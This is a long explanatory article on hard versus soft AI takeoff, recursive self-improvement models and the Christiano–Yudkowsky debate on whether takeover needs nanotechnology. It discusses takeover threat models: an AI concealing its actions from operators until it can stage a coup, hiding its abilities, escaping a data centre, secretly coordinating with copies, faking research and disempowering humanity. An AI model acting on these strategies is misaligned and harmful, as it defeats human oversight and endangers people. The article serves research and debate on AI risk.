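# Hard and soft AI takeoff, and whether an AI takeover would need nanotechnology

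## What "hard takeoff", "soft takeoff" and "takeover" mean

*Takeoff* is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In a *takeover*, which could happen during or after takeoff, AI systems deliberately and irreversibly take power from humans. Researchers who take both ideas seriously have argued for years about how long takeoff would last, and whether a single system could emerge from it strong enough to overpower everyone else. The argument often involves *molecular nanotechnology*, a proposed technology in which machines build products, including copies of themselves, by placing atoms or molecules precisely. In the best-known takeover story, a newly powerful AI designs such machines and uses them to take over.

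### Two pictures of the transition

A *hard takeoff* (also "fast takeoff" or "foom") lasts days to months, too short for the world to adapt. In one scenario, economic growth is normal and most experts still think transformative AI is decades away when an AI system inside one company becomes good enough at AI research to produce a better version of itself. The new version does the same research better, creating a loop called *recursive self-improvement*. A few weeks later the company has a *superintelligence*, an AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and almost nobody outside the company knows. If the system's goals conflict with its makers' goals, the takeover may be the first public sign of the change.

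A *soft takeoff*, or slow takeoff, takes years and is visible to everyone. AI systems first do a tenth of the world's research and office work, then half, then nearly all of it. Output grows faster each year. Governments argue about what to do, and companies hand decisions to machines because their competitors already have. By the time any one system could beat the whole world, humans may have reached *obsolescence*, meaning that their labour and judgement no longer matter to research, production or defence.

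Either a hard or a soft takeoff can end in a takeover. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and the best-known defender of the soft takeoff view, wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that powerful AI systems have "a good chance" of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. Either kind of takeoff can also end in *loss of control*, a wider category in which humans can no longer steer the outcome, whether or not anything seized power. An economy that runs on machine decisions nobody can follow or reverse would count. A takeover that killed or scattered the human workforce would also require *self-sufficiency*, the ability of AI systems to keep their power, chips and machines running without human workers.

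### Four questions under one label

People use "hard" and "soft" takeoff to answer at least four different questions, though the terms sound as if they are only about speed. Someone can consistently answer "hard" to one of these questions and "soft" to another.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard classes of takeoff speed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, he counted a takeoff of minutes to days as fast, one of months or years as moderate, and one of decades or centuries as slow. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and could not exclude a slow one. He measures takeoff from human-level machine intelligence to "strong" superintelligence, a level vastly beyond the combined intellect of present-day humanity. Between the two come *crossover*, after which the system itself does most of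 the work of improving it, and then the point where one system is as capable as all of civilisation. Measuring only as far as either of those points would make the same takeoff shorter. Its length also depends on where it is said to start. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence, points out that people who use a mild definition of human-level AI start counting early, and so exaggerate how long takeoff will last. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, likewise calls the criteria for takeoff having occurred "generally ambiguous".

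Takeoffs also differ in whether ability rises smoothly or in jumps. A jump, or *discontinuity*, is an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what past trends would have predicted. Researchers can express its size as the number of years of earlier progress it equals. A smooth takeoff can still be fast. Tom Davidson's model, as *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports it, has no jumps, yet it gives only about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems less than a year later. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth path could reach superintelligence at an earlier date than a jumpy one, because AI would already be speeding up AI research in the middle years, whereas on a jumpy path nobody seriously applies AI to AI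 development until near the end.

Takeoff scenarios also differ in how far ahead the leading actor gets. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for one actor to overpower all others if it chooses. The economist Robin Hanson, who took the gradual side of the first big public debate on takeoff, mainly denied that any one project would get such a lead. He accepted that growth could be very fast, and in his own economic modelling, machine intelligence could make the world economy double every few months. Very fast growth with no dominant project doesn't fit naturally on a scale from hard to soft.

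The last question is how long it takes to turn intelligence into physical power, meaning factories, weapons, robots and new materials. Cotra thinks most of the remaining disagreement is about this. She suggests supposing that AI automates all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft in 2028, then asking how many years of progress, at the average pace of the past 20 years, each calendar year would bring. On the fast view, the software improves itself to an extreme level within months while physical technology barely changes, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the feedback loop isn't complete until machines have also automated the physical side of making AI. People would see the signs earlier, but the world would still become unrecognisable within a few years. Cotra reads many sceptics of AI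 risk as expecting no takeoff at all, with automated science making research modestly faster or only keeping it from slowing down.

Her yardstick also links this question to the previous one. A six-month lead in AI would probably give the leader a decisive strategic advantage if it produced a centuries-long lead in weapons, but probably not if it produced only a six-month lead in weapons.

The answers differ most when smooth progress ends in a sudden coup. Suppose an AI system gets steadily better at hiding what it does from its operators. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of hard takeoff, used this case in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their exchange. While the system can conceal only 95% of the meaning of its actions, it has good reason to behave well, because its operators would catch it if it didn't. Once it is confident that it can conceal everything, it has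 a reason to strike. It could therefore go from behaving well to attempting a coup in a month when its skill grew by the same small amount as in every month before. In the 2022 list, Christiano says there is a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt "coup" with little opportunity for resistance, and he complains that people keep replacing this possibility with duller stories. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about what the world would look like just before the coup.

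### How fast "slow" is

Christiano (2018) wanted a definition that people could check against statistics. *Takeoff speeds* calls takeoff slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Takeoff is fast if a one-year doubling arrives with no four-year doubling before it. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

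The growth rates behind these phrases follow from one formula. If output grows by a fraction $g$ each year, it doubles after $T$ years, where

$$(1+g)^T = 2, \qquad T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}, \qquad g = 2^{1/T} - 1.$$

| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23.4 years | 3% (roughly the recent world rate) |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

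A "slow" takeoff thus requires world output to grow by an average of about 19% a year for four years, about six times the recent rate. If the one-year doubling follows immediately, world output quadruples in five years, rather than the 47 it would take at 3% growth. Christiano's slow takeoff would usually count as moderate on Bostrom's scale, where slow means decades or centuries.

A slow takeoff might not feel slow to people living through it, either. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* includes a simple model in which AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, AI produces about 1, 4, 11, 33, 100 and then 300 in successive years. The total grows by 2%, 7%, 20% and 50%, and then it doubles. In the four years before that doubling, the total rises from 101 to 200, and ordinary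 growth in human output would take it past a full doubling, so this scenario meets Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. Yet two years before the first one-year doubling begins, AI produces only a ninth of what humans do, and total output has grown by 7% over the previous year.

In this model, the test's result depends on how fast AI output grows. If it grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI produces just an eighth of what humans do, and total output has not come close to doubling in the four years before. The same test now classifies the takeoff as "fast", though AI output follows a smooth exponential in both cases.

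The test has caused trouble partly because it uses fixed periods of time. If a one-year doubling of world output starts in 2031, the four-year doubling must have begun by 2027 for the takeoff to count as slow. Anyone who expects superintelligence within a very few years, followed by an economic explosion, is therefore predicting a fast takeoff by this definition, even if AI ability rises gradually. World output has not yet doubled in either four years or one.

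A more serious problem is that output may be the wrong measure. Christiano chose it as a proxy for other effects, including military advantage. Yudkowsky's main expectation in the 2021 exchange was that growth would stay around 5% a year until everybody died within seconds. He was willing to predict that no four-year doubling would come first, provided that an AI consuming the solar system counted as the one-year doubling. He thought regulation and ordinary reluctance would keep useful but limited AI out of much of the economy, since a system that designs a vaccine in an hour still has to wait for approvals. An AI that builds its own physical technology in secret would not have to wait for anyone. If he is right about that, growth would stay steady until the end, so we could infer little from steady growth about how close the end was.

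### From Good to the two lists of 2022

The idea of runaway machine improvement is older than the word "takeoff". In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than humans at every intellectual task could design even better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual task. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts a 2008 blog debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky about how fast AI would take off. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies and building on each advance, so that no single moment would stand out as the takeoff. Yudkowsky expected the process to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Hanson also thought that the first human-level machines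 would be uploaded human brains. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading, which makes his version of gradualism less relevant, but his doubts about a single runaway project do not depend on uploading.

Bostrom's book brought the subject to a wider public in 2014 and leaned towards a faster takeoff. Christiano's essay of February 2018 then made a new argument for a gradual takeoff, which did not depend on uploaded brains. He argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, and that one will already change the world. He contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with an acceleration across the broad economy. This contrast again combines speed, smoothness and the number of leading projects, which may be one reason "slow" came to have so many meanings.

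Yudkowsky worked through the essay paragraph by paragraph in September 2021, and a long exchange with Christiano followed. Much of it concerned historical analogies. They also looked for near-term questions on which their forecasts would differ, so that events could settle part of the disagreement. This was difficult because both tended to extend existing trends for the next few years, and their forecasts differed most about later periods, when it might no longer be possible to collect on a bet.

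In June 2022 Yudkowsky and Christiano each published a list. Yudkowsky's gave his reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone, and relied on the idea of a *pivotal act*, a single action by an aligned AI's operators that ends the danger from other AIs. Christiano's reply, dated 19 June, listed substantial agreements before his disagreements. He expected it to take years rather than decades to get from AI with a large impact on the world to an unrecognisably transformed world, with "a real chance that it's months". He rejected the search for pivotal acts, arguing that aligned systems could reduce the danger gradually, partly by using up the *free energy*, the unexploited opportunities that a newly capable AI could use to gain power. He also doubted the nanotechnology scenario, because he expected less capable systems to have killed humans by more ordinary means, or to have transformed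 research, before any AI could carry it out.

In the discussion around the 2021 exchange, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own output test, at about 30%, which *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports as about one in three. He put 10 to 20% on the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky describes. He had first called his threshold faster than any plausible historical precedent. Other researchers then found two comparable accelerations, around the rise of agriculture, in one reconstruction of ancient world output. Christiano conceded that he had probably been wrong, but doubted the underlying numbers.

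## The case for a sudden jump by one system

For a hard takeoff, AI ability has to climb much faster near the end than it does now, and one project has to collect most of the gain. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* offers a simple formula for the speed:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort and skill that people or machines put into improving an AI. Recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it further. Neither quantity has a natural unit, so the formula can't produce a forecast, but it separates two theories that people often confuse. In the first, AI systems take over AI research and increase optimization power. In the second, somebody discovers a much better kind of AI that is easy to improve, and progress is sudden even if humans do all the work. Most of what AI companies measured in 2026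 is relevant only to the automation of research.

### Self-improvement on fixed hardware

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) disagree in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They argue that even if AI did all of its own research, progress could slow as ideas became harder to find, or stall for lack of some other input. Yudkowsky was more optimistic about the returns in his 2013 paper on the same problem, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. According to the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) in *Foom & Doom 1*, Yudkowsky thought AI would become far better than people at AI research because he considered human brains very inefficient, and human institutions even more so.

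A small model shows what the two sides are disagreeing about. Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Let $A$ be software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work each chip delivers. Doubling $A$ doubles the number of AI researchers the company can run. Let $E$ be all the research effort to date, and let $r$ be the number of times $A$ doubles when $E$ doubles, so that

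$$A \propto E^{\,r}.$$

For one more doubling of $A$, $E$ must grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much new effort as the one before, but twice as many researchers are now supplying it. Dividing the first number by the second gives the time for each doubling as a multiple of the time for the last:

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r-1}.$$

If the first doubling takes six months, the results look like this:

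| $r$ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 38 months |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 27 years |

With $r = 2$, the tenth doubling takes about eight days, and in the model infinitely many more follow within the next three weeks. Real software would reach some limit first, so realistically the result would be a burst of about 20 months that ends when the improvements run out. With $r = 0.7$, progress continues, but each doubling takes about a third longer than the last.

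The value of $r$ also affects whether one project pulls away. If two companies follow the $r = 2$ path and one starts three months earlier, the leader has completed less than half a doubling when the second starts. By the time the leader finishes its tenth doubling, the other has finished five, so the leader's software is 32 times as efficient. With $r = 0.7$, the advantage from the same head start shrinks almost to nothing. Theft, shared staff or a rival's larger stock of chips could close the gap, but they would have to do it quickly if $r$ is well above 1.

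### Estimates of r, and the shortage of experiments

To estimate $r$, Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They take efficiency and effort to have each roughly tripled every year, which gives $r = \ln 3 / \ln 3 = 1$, the border between a burst and a fade. This result is imprecise, because the estimates they list for the yearly gain in efficiency range from 1.5-fold, for the first phase of training at small scale, to tenfold, for the whole process of building a model. If research effort still triples each year, $r$ could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1.

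In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required an ever-larger research effort, which gives some reason to expect diminishing returns in AI research too. Eth and Davidson nevertheless concluded in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the feedback loop created by AI systems doing AI research could overcome those diminishing returns.

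A harder problem is that these estimates come from years when computing power and staff grew together. In the fixed-hardware model only cognitive work grows, but AI researchers, like human ones, need chips to test their ideas. According to an automatically generated summary of Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, computing power may have about two-thirds of the weight in AI research and cognitive work one-third. Doubling cognitive work alone would then count as only a third of a doubling of research effort. On the summary's figures, $r$ falls from about 0.95 to about 0.3, and each doubling would take over four times as long as the last.

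That calculation assumes that extra thinking always helps a little. It might instead stop helping. Economists describe this possibility with a formula in which $K$ is computing power, $L$ is cognitive work and $R$ is the resulting pace of research, all set to 1 today:

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The parameter $\rho$ describes how well one input can replace the other. When it is negative, both inputs are essential, and $R$ has a ceiling of $2^{-1/\rho}$ however large $L$ becomes. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through the case of $\rho = -0.2$, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times. The ceiling is very sensitive to $\rho$, falling to 4 if $\rho = -0.5$ and rising to about 1,000 if $\rho = -0.1$. Epoch AI, a research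 organisation that has pressed the bottleneck argument, admitted that it knew of no good estimate of $\rho$ for AI research.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to produce one by fitting two versions of the formula to data they assembled on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

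Even a firm ceiling might not prevent a hard takeoff, since a thirtyfold speed-up would fit 30 years of software progress into one. A burst of progress also doesn't require $r$ to exceed 1, because full automation would itself cause a large one-off increase in research effort. The blog post *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a technical note in which $r$ is 0.7 and the first year after full automation still brings 3.5 years' worth of progress, with no new chips. The acceleration would then fade.

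Several other things could cut a burst short. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI makes one of them need a thousand times less computing power but cannot improve the other, the total only halves. Some processes also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can get only twice as fast. And recent evidence suggests that many improvements in AI software help mainly in very large training runs. In an extreme case, better algorithms would eventually add nothing until the company got more chips, which would undermine the fixed-hardware model.

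*Lossy self-improvement*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, predicts that this sort of friction will dominate. It expects AI to become central to AI development, but with waste and repetition increasing as companies add agents and chips, and progress looking closer to a straight line than an exponential. This is a reasonable description of large research projects in general, but it doesn't show whether the losses are big enough to bring $r$ below 1.

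### A better kind of AI

Byrnes expects a hard takeoff even without any of this. He thinks large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding agents, will never become superintelligent. His test is whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and build it to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help. People can do this, so some algorithm can too. He expects researchers to find that algorithm eventually, and he expects it to resemble the human brain's.

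His main evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. After decades of research, nobody knows how it works, so at least one very powerful learning method remains undiscovered. The design must also be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain fit inside the human genome. He calls this algorithm a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

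Byrnes also argues that a single brain-like AI design would suffice for every job. A person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot by remote control with a few hours of practice. He expects a brain-like AI to pick up robotics or industrial design the same way, without humans or machines having to run a separate research project to adapt it to each field.

He guesses that once a system of the new kind does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take another 0 to 30 person-years of research. By his account, AI systems in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI companies automate their own research, put in millions of person-years to cross the same gap. He puts the calendar time from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence at two years at most. At the low end, a single training run might pass both points within a week.

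Byrnes argues that the last stretch would be short because a brain-like system would learn differently from a language model. Language models imitate an enormous body of human writing, which gives them useful abilities early but, he thinks, limits them to roughly what humans already know. A brain-like system would lack this head start and have to build up its own understanding, as DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero did by playing against itself. It would attract little attention until it could do something that language models couldn't. By then most of the hard work would be over, and its developers could add more artificial neurons, run it faster, or make copies that share what they learn.

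In terms of Bostrom's formula, *AI 2027* describes high recalcitrance, but optimization power rises fast enough to outweigh it. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low once the new design works. He thinks self-improvement might follow but considers it almost irrelevant, because an AI able to transform AI research could already transform everything else.

Byrnes therefore expects superintelligence to arrive in a world much like today's, perhaps before its developers have finished testing it. He does not expect world output to double over four years first, as it would in Christiano's slow takeoff. He also thinks a decisive strategic advantage would be hard to avoid. Even if weaker AIs spread through the economy for five years and used up every opportunity they could find, he thinks a much more capable system would find new ones. In his view, only an implausibly gradual series of steps could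 prevent this.

The obvious objection is that someone would have found such a profitable design already. Byrnes concedes that such breakthroughs are rare, but points to simple ideas that came late, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture that had long gone unproven when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. These cases show that markets can miss things, but they give much less support to the claim that a missed AI design is a short step from superintelligence.

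A critical comment on Byrnes's essay focuses on that step. The critic argues that before anyone has the finished algorithm, someone will have a worse version that needs far more computing power. Companies with large data centres will run it anyway, and will probably combine it with language models to get results sooner. On this view, someone with a big cluster would have automated large parts of AI research more than a year before a superintelligence could be trained on a single gaming card. The critic also points out that a short guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but getting from that core to today's systems took years.

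The critic also argues from the game of Go. AlphaGo Zero, a close relative of AlphaZero, seems to have gained 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill for every tenfold increase in computing power. At about that rate, going from a skilled player to one far beyond any human would take roughly 30 to 300 times more computing power. The critic expects lower real-world returns around the level of top human experts, about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. If that rate held over the whole range, the same improvement would take about 40,000 times more computing power.

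How much this matters depends on how much computing power the first human-level system needs. Byrnes guesses that one consumer graphics card could train such a system, using a thousandth of the computing power that went into the leading language models of 2022. Scaling that up 40,000 times would take a large data centre, which several companies already own. If the first system needs a thousand times more computing power than Byrnes thinks, as the critic expects, the same scaling would require chips that nobody has built. Byrnes's estimate rests on his opinions about what the brain computes, and he does not defend the estimate in the essay.

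Jacob Cannell, an AI developer who has written against fast takeoff, argues that the brain already computes close to the physical limits of energy efficiency. If so, engineers have less room to improve on it than Yudkowsky supposed, and very large gains over human ability would need correspondingly large machines and power supplies. That would make "brain in a box" a poor description of a superintelligence, though it would not stop anyone discovering the brain's algorithm and running it in a data centre.

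Byrnes answers all such objections by asking what exactly would slow the new kind of AI down. For takeoff to be gradual, something must take years to fix while still letting the system do impressive work, and he can't think what that would be. The critic's candidate is the slow work of closing a thousandfold efficiency gap with the brain. In a passage added in July 2026, Byrnes argues that language models have a long history of efficiency gains largely because they depend on data and computing power, a dependence that a brain-like system would not share. This does not settle the disagreement. His account explains why the first impressive system would come late in the research, but "late" could still leave thousands of person-years to go, and his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is, as he admits, a guess.

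### The argument from human evolution

Both theories draw support from human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, and their brains have the same general plan. Yet humans invented farming, computers and rockets with essentially one brain design, which evolved for none of those tasks. If a modest amount of further evolution led from apes to Moon landings, AI developers might go from a mediocre system to an overwhelming one just as abruptly. Yudkowsky also takes the ape-to-human record as evidence that improving intelligence does not become drastically harder as intelligence rises.

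Christiano answered this in *Takeoff speeds*. Evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, and their ability to build things or pass on culture was largely a by-product. It's unsurprising that fairly simple changes could greatly improve abilities that had not been under selection. When those abilities began to matter for survival, selection started to act on them, and progress was very fast by evolutionary standards. AI developers, however, try to make their systems useful at every stage, so they should already have made the kind of easy improvements that evolution had not made in chimpanzees.

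This is a good reply when developers select for the ability in question. AI companies now test their models on AI research and train them to be better at it, so a sudden chimp-to-human jump in that skill would be surprising. The reply is weaker against Byrnes's argument, because developers have little to select for in an obscure design that can't yet do anything useful. Such a design could remain in roughly the chimpanzee's position until it works.

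Evolution also provides an argument against a sudden jump. A change usually persists only if the animals carrying it do at least as well as their rivals, so the brain's algorithm probably grew out of many parts that were useful separately. Weaker brain-like AIs might then be useful too. But engineers who copy a finished brain need not assemble the parts in the order that evolution did, so their copy, like an engine copied piece by piece, may not work until the last part is in place.

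### Measurements in late 2026

AI already helps with AI research. Anthropic found that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leads" is the second-highest level on Epoch AI's scale and means that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude had not reached the highest level, with no human involved, in any area that the company measured.

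The 26% figure measures the share of work done by machines, which is relevant to self-improvement, but it doesn't measure speed. If humans still do the slowest part, handing a quarter of the work to machines may save little time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update covering March to October 2026, shows uneven progress that could create this kind of bottleneck. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23%. Their success rate was 79% at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

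OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. With computing power weighted at two-thirds and labour at one-third, as in the summary of Ho and Whitfill, these answers imply that the agents increase a team's research output by about 20 to 27%. This is a crude estimate from a survey, but it is far less than a doubling.

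A larger effect appeared at Anthropic. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an 11-week assessment of the company. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that Anthropic's benchmark results had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. METR found no convincing evidence that a major bottleneck would slow progress over the next year, but it also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training.

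This is the best direct evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development, but it has weaknesses. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 around the headline figure. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before selling shares to the public, and redacted what METR considered the most useful evidence. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether AI caused the speedup.

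If the figure is right, the effect on research work may be larger than it looks. Linch (2026) notes in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI assistance doesn't directly give a company more chips or data, so doubling overall progress takes much more than twice the research work. With the one-third weighting and fixed computing power, doubling research effort would take eight times as much cognitive work.

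A company can double its pace without entering a runaway loop. For that, each gain must produce a larger one without growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Cunningham and colleagues tried to test this in September, before METR's assessment. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the response of research effort to AI capability, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the response of capability to software efficiency. The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On that scale $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is about 6.5. With $r = 1$, research effort must rise by at least $1/6.5$, or about 15%, for each additional point on the index.

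The economists estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. Models had improved by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero. Since $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$, the gain was about 9% per point, and the loop had a little over half the strength it needed. The economists think the engineers' estimate is very probably too high, which would make the loop even weaker, but they also think the benefit per point is rising.

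The result depends heavily on $r$. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate they list, $r$ rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the 9% figure would exceed. Faster growth in research effort would lower $r$, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their measurements are consistent with a runaway loop in late 2026.

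Such a loop might also be narrower than the takeover story requires. AI could become excellent at problems with quick, automatic checks, such as making code run faster, while improving much more slowly at work where feedback is scarce. Cunningham and colleagues consider narrow acceleration more likely than broad acceleration in the near term. Their paper also cites research judgement as a possible bottleneck, but AI's judgement seems to be improving. In one comparison of decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

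None of these measurements tests Byrnes's main claim. He expects the next kind of AI to arrive "probably" 5 to 25 years from now and to look unimportant until two years or less before superintelligence. We would therefore expect it to be absent from company reports whether or not he is right. The measurements do count against one of his supporting claims, that language models will remain ordinary productivity tools like code editors and search engines. A near-doubling of progress at a leading company, mostly due to AI, is more than we would expect from such tools.

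Automated researchers might also find the new design themselves. Byrnes doubts that language models will do this, but says his picture of what happens after the discovery would be the same if they did.

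## The case that weaker systems make humans obsolete first

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano accepts that a powerful enough AI would overpower humanity with nanotechnology if someone were "magically given" it and failed to align it. But developers will have to build weaker systems first. He thinks that by the time an AI can win decisively with nanotechnology, those systems will either have killed people in "more boring ways" or have radically advanced human research.

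This claim is about the order of events, and neither outcome is reassuring. Either people die sooner and by more conventional means, or AI does so much of the world's research that human scientists may hardly matter, and earlier inventions have already transformed the world by the time nanotechnology arrives.

Christiano says that he is stating most of his disagreements without argument. Much of the support for this one comes from two conversations he had with Yudkowsky in September 2021, the second of which included Ajeya Cotra. Put together, the case has four premises:

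1. AI ability grows in steps, so a slightly weaker system exists well before any overwhelming one.
2. Training rewards visible achievement, so AI systems show their abilities instead of hiding them.
3. People put useful abilities to work soon after they appear.
4. Inventing nanotechnology is harder than most research, and harder than some other ways of defeating humanity.

### How big the steps are

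In the first conversation, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed a system that could "foom", or improve itself to superintelligence, in a day. Christiano argued that a system that could do so in a month would have existed years earlier, and so would have foomed first. A week later, in Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he described a curve of how long successive AIs would take to foom with no human help. His natural guess was that this time halves every year. At that rate, about 13 years separate a system that needs two years from one that needs two hours.

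A short calculation shows how the steepness of the curve affects the speed of takeoff. Suppose the time needed starts at $F_0$ and halves every $h$ years, and each new system starts improving itself as soon as it exists. A system that appears at time $t$ then finishes at

$$t + F_0\,2^{-t/h}.$$

Early systems have a head start but work slowly, while late ones work fast but start late. Setting the derivative to zero gives the system that finishes first, which is the one that needs

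$$F = \frac{h}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44\,h.$$

If the time a foom takes halves every year, the first one to finish takes about 17 months, and if it halves every month, about six weeks. A two-hour foom could finish first only if that time were halving about every 83 minutes. The calculation ignores human researchers, and Christiano expects people and AIs working together to make faster progress than AIs alone for some time.

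Yudkowsky agreed that slower fooms become possible before faster ones, but not that they come years earlier. He also doubted that the curve exists for weak systems. GPT-3, then the best-known language model, would not have reached superintelligence however long it ran, and Christiano accepted this. So at some point the time needed to get there must drop from infinity to a finite number. Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky expects the first finite number to be small and Christiano expects it to be large. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement. If the number is large, AI-assisted human research stays ahead for years of any AI improving itself alone, but if it is a few hours, no slower foom comes before the fast one.

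Yudkowsky compares the drop to a nuclear pile. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies out, and if it leads to 1.001, the reaction grows. But a pile at 1.001 needs about 700 generations of neutrons to double its output. The growth seems abrupt because each generation lasts a small fraction of a second, whereas a generation of AI research currently lasts months. In the fixed-hardware model of the last section, moving from the threshold of $r = 1$ to $r = 1.2$ only shortens the time for ten doublings from five years to a little over three. Crossing a threshold in the feedback loop therefore produces a sudden foom only if each cycle is also very short or the system crosses the threshold by a wide margin.

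The historical evidence is mixed. Christiano thinks big jumps happen mainly in fields where few people have been trying. His example was the board game Go, on which researchers had spent little before DeepMind began working on it. He first estimated that AlphaZero was about five years ahead of the older trend, then changed his estimate to ten. He expects no jump that large in an industry that has already spent enormous sums on the same problem.

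Yudkowsky's examples were the atomic bomb and the Wright brothers' aeroplane. The Wrights' prototypes from a year earlier did not fly 80% as well. Christiano called the bomb the outer limit of what he found plausible for AI. Even the bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars to build, and he thought it would have taken a few more years and tens of billions more to become significantly more cost-effective than conventional weapons.

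Heavy spending makes a jump less likely in language models, which now get most of the industry's money and attention, but it does much less to rule out a jump in an obscure design like the one Byrnes expects.

Even if useful and dangerous abilities both grow smoothly, the dangerous ones could also reach the critical level first. For example, an AI might learn to escape from its operators before it could run a research programme, and faking research may be easier than doing it. If such an AI then defeated humanity by ordinary means, Christiano's prediction would still be correct. If it hid and kept improving elsewhere, it might do its most impressive work unseen.

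### Would an AI show what it can do?

In many of Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI conceals its abilities while it waits for a chance to take over. Christiano thinks training makes concealment difficult. Developers reward impressive work, and training adjusts the system towards whatever scores well, so it tends to remove any habit of holding back. He argues that before any system can develop nanotechnology, developers will "definitely" have had one that did something slightly less impressive.

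This is a good argument about abilities that developers measure and reward. But they are unlikely to train an AI to escape from a data centre or to coordinate secretly with its copies, so a system could improve at those things without showing it. Byrnes adds that the brain-like AI he expects would keep learning after its developers had tested it. They might correctly find that it knew nothing about a subject, and it might then master the subject in a day.

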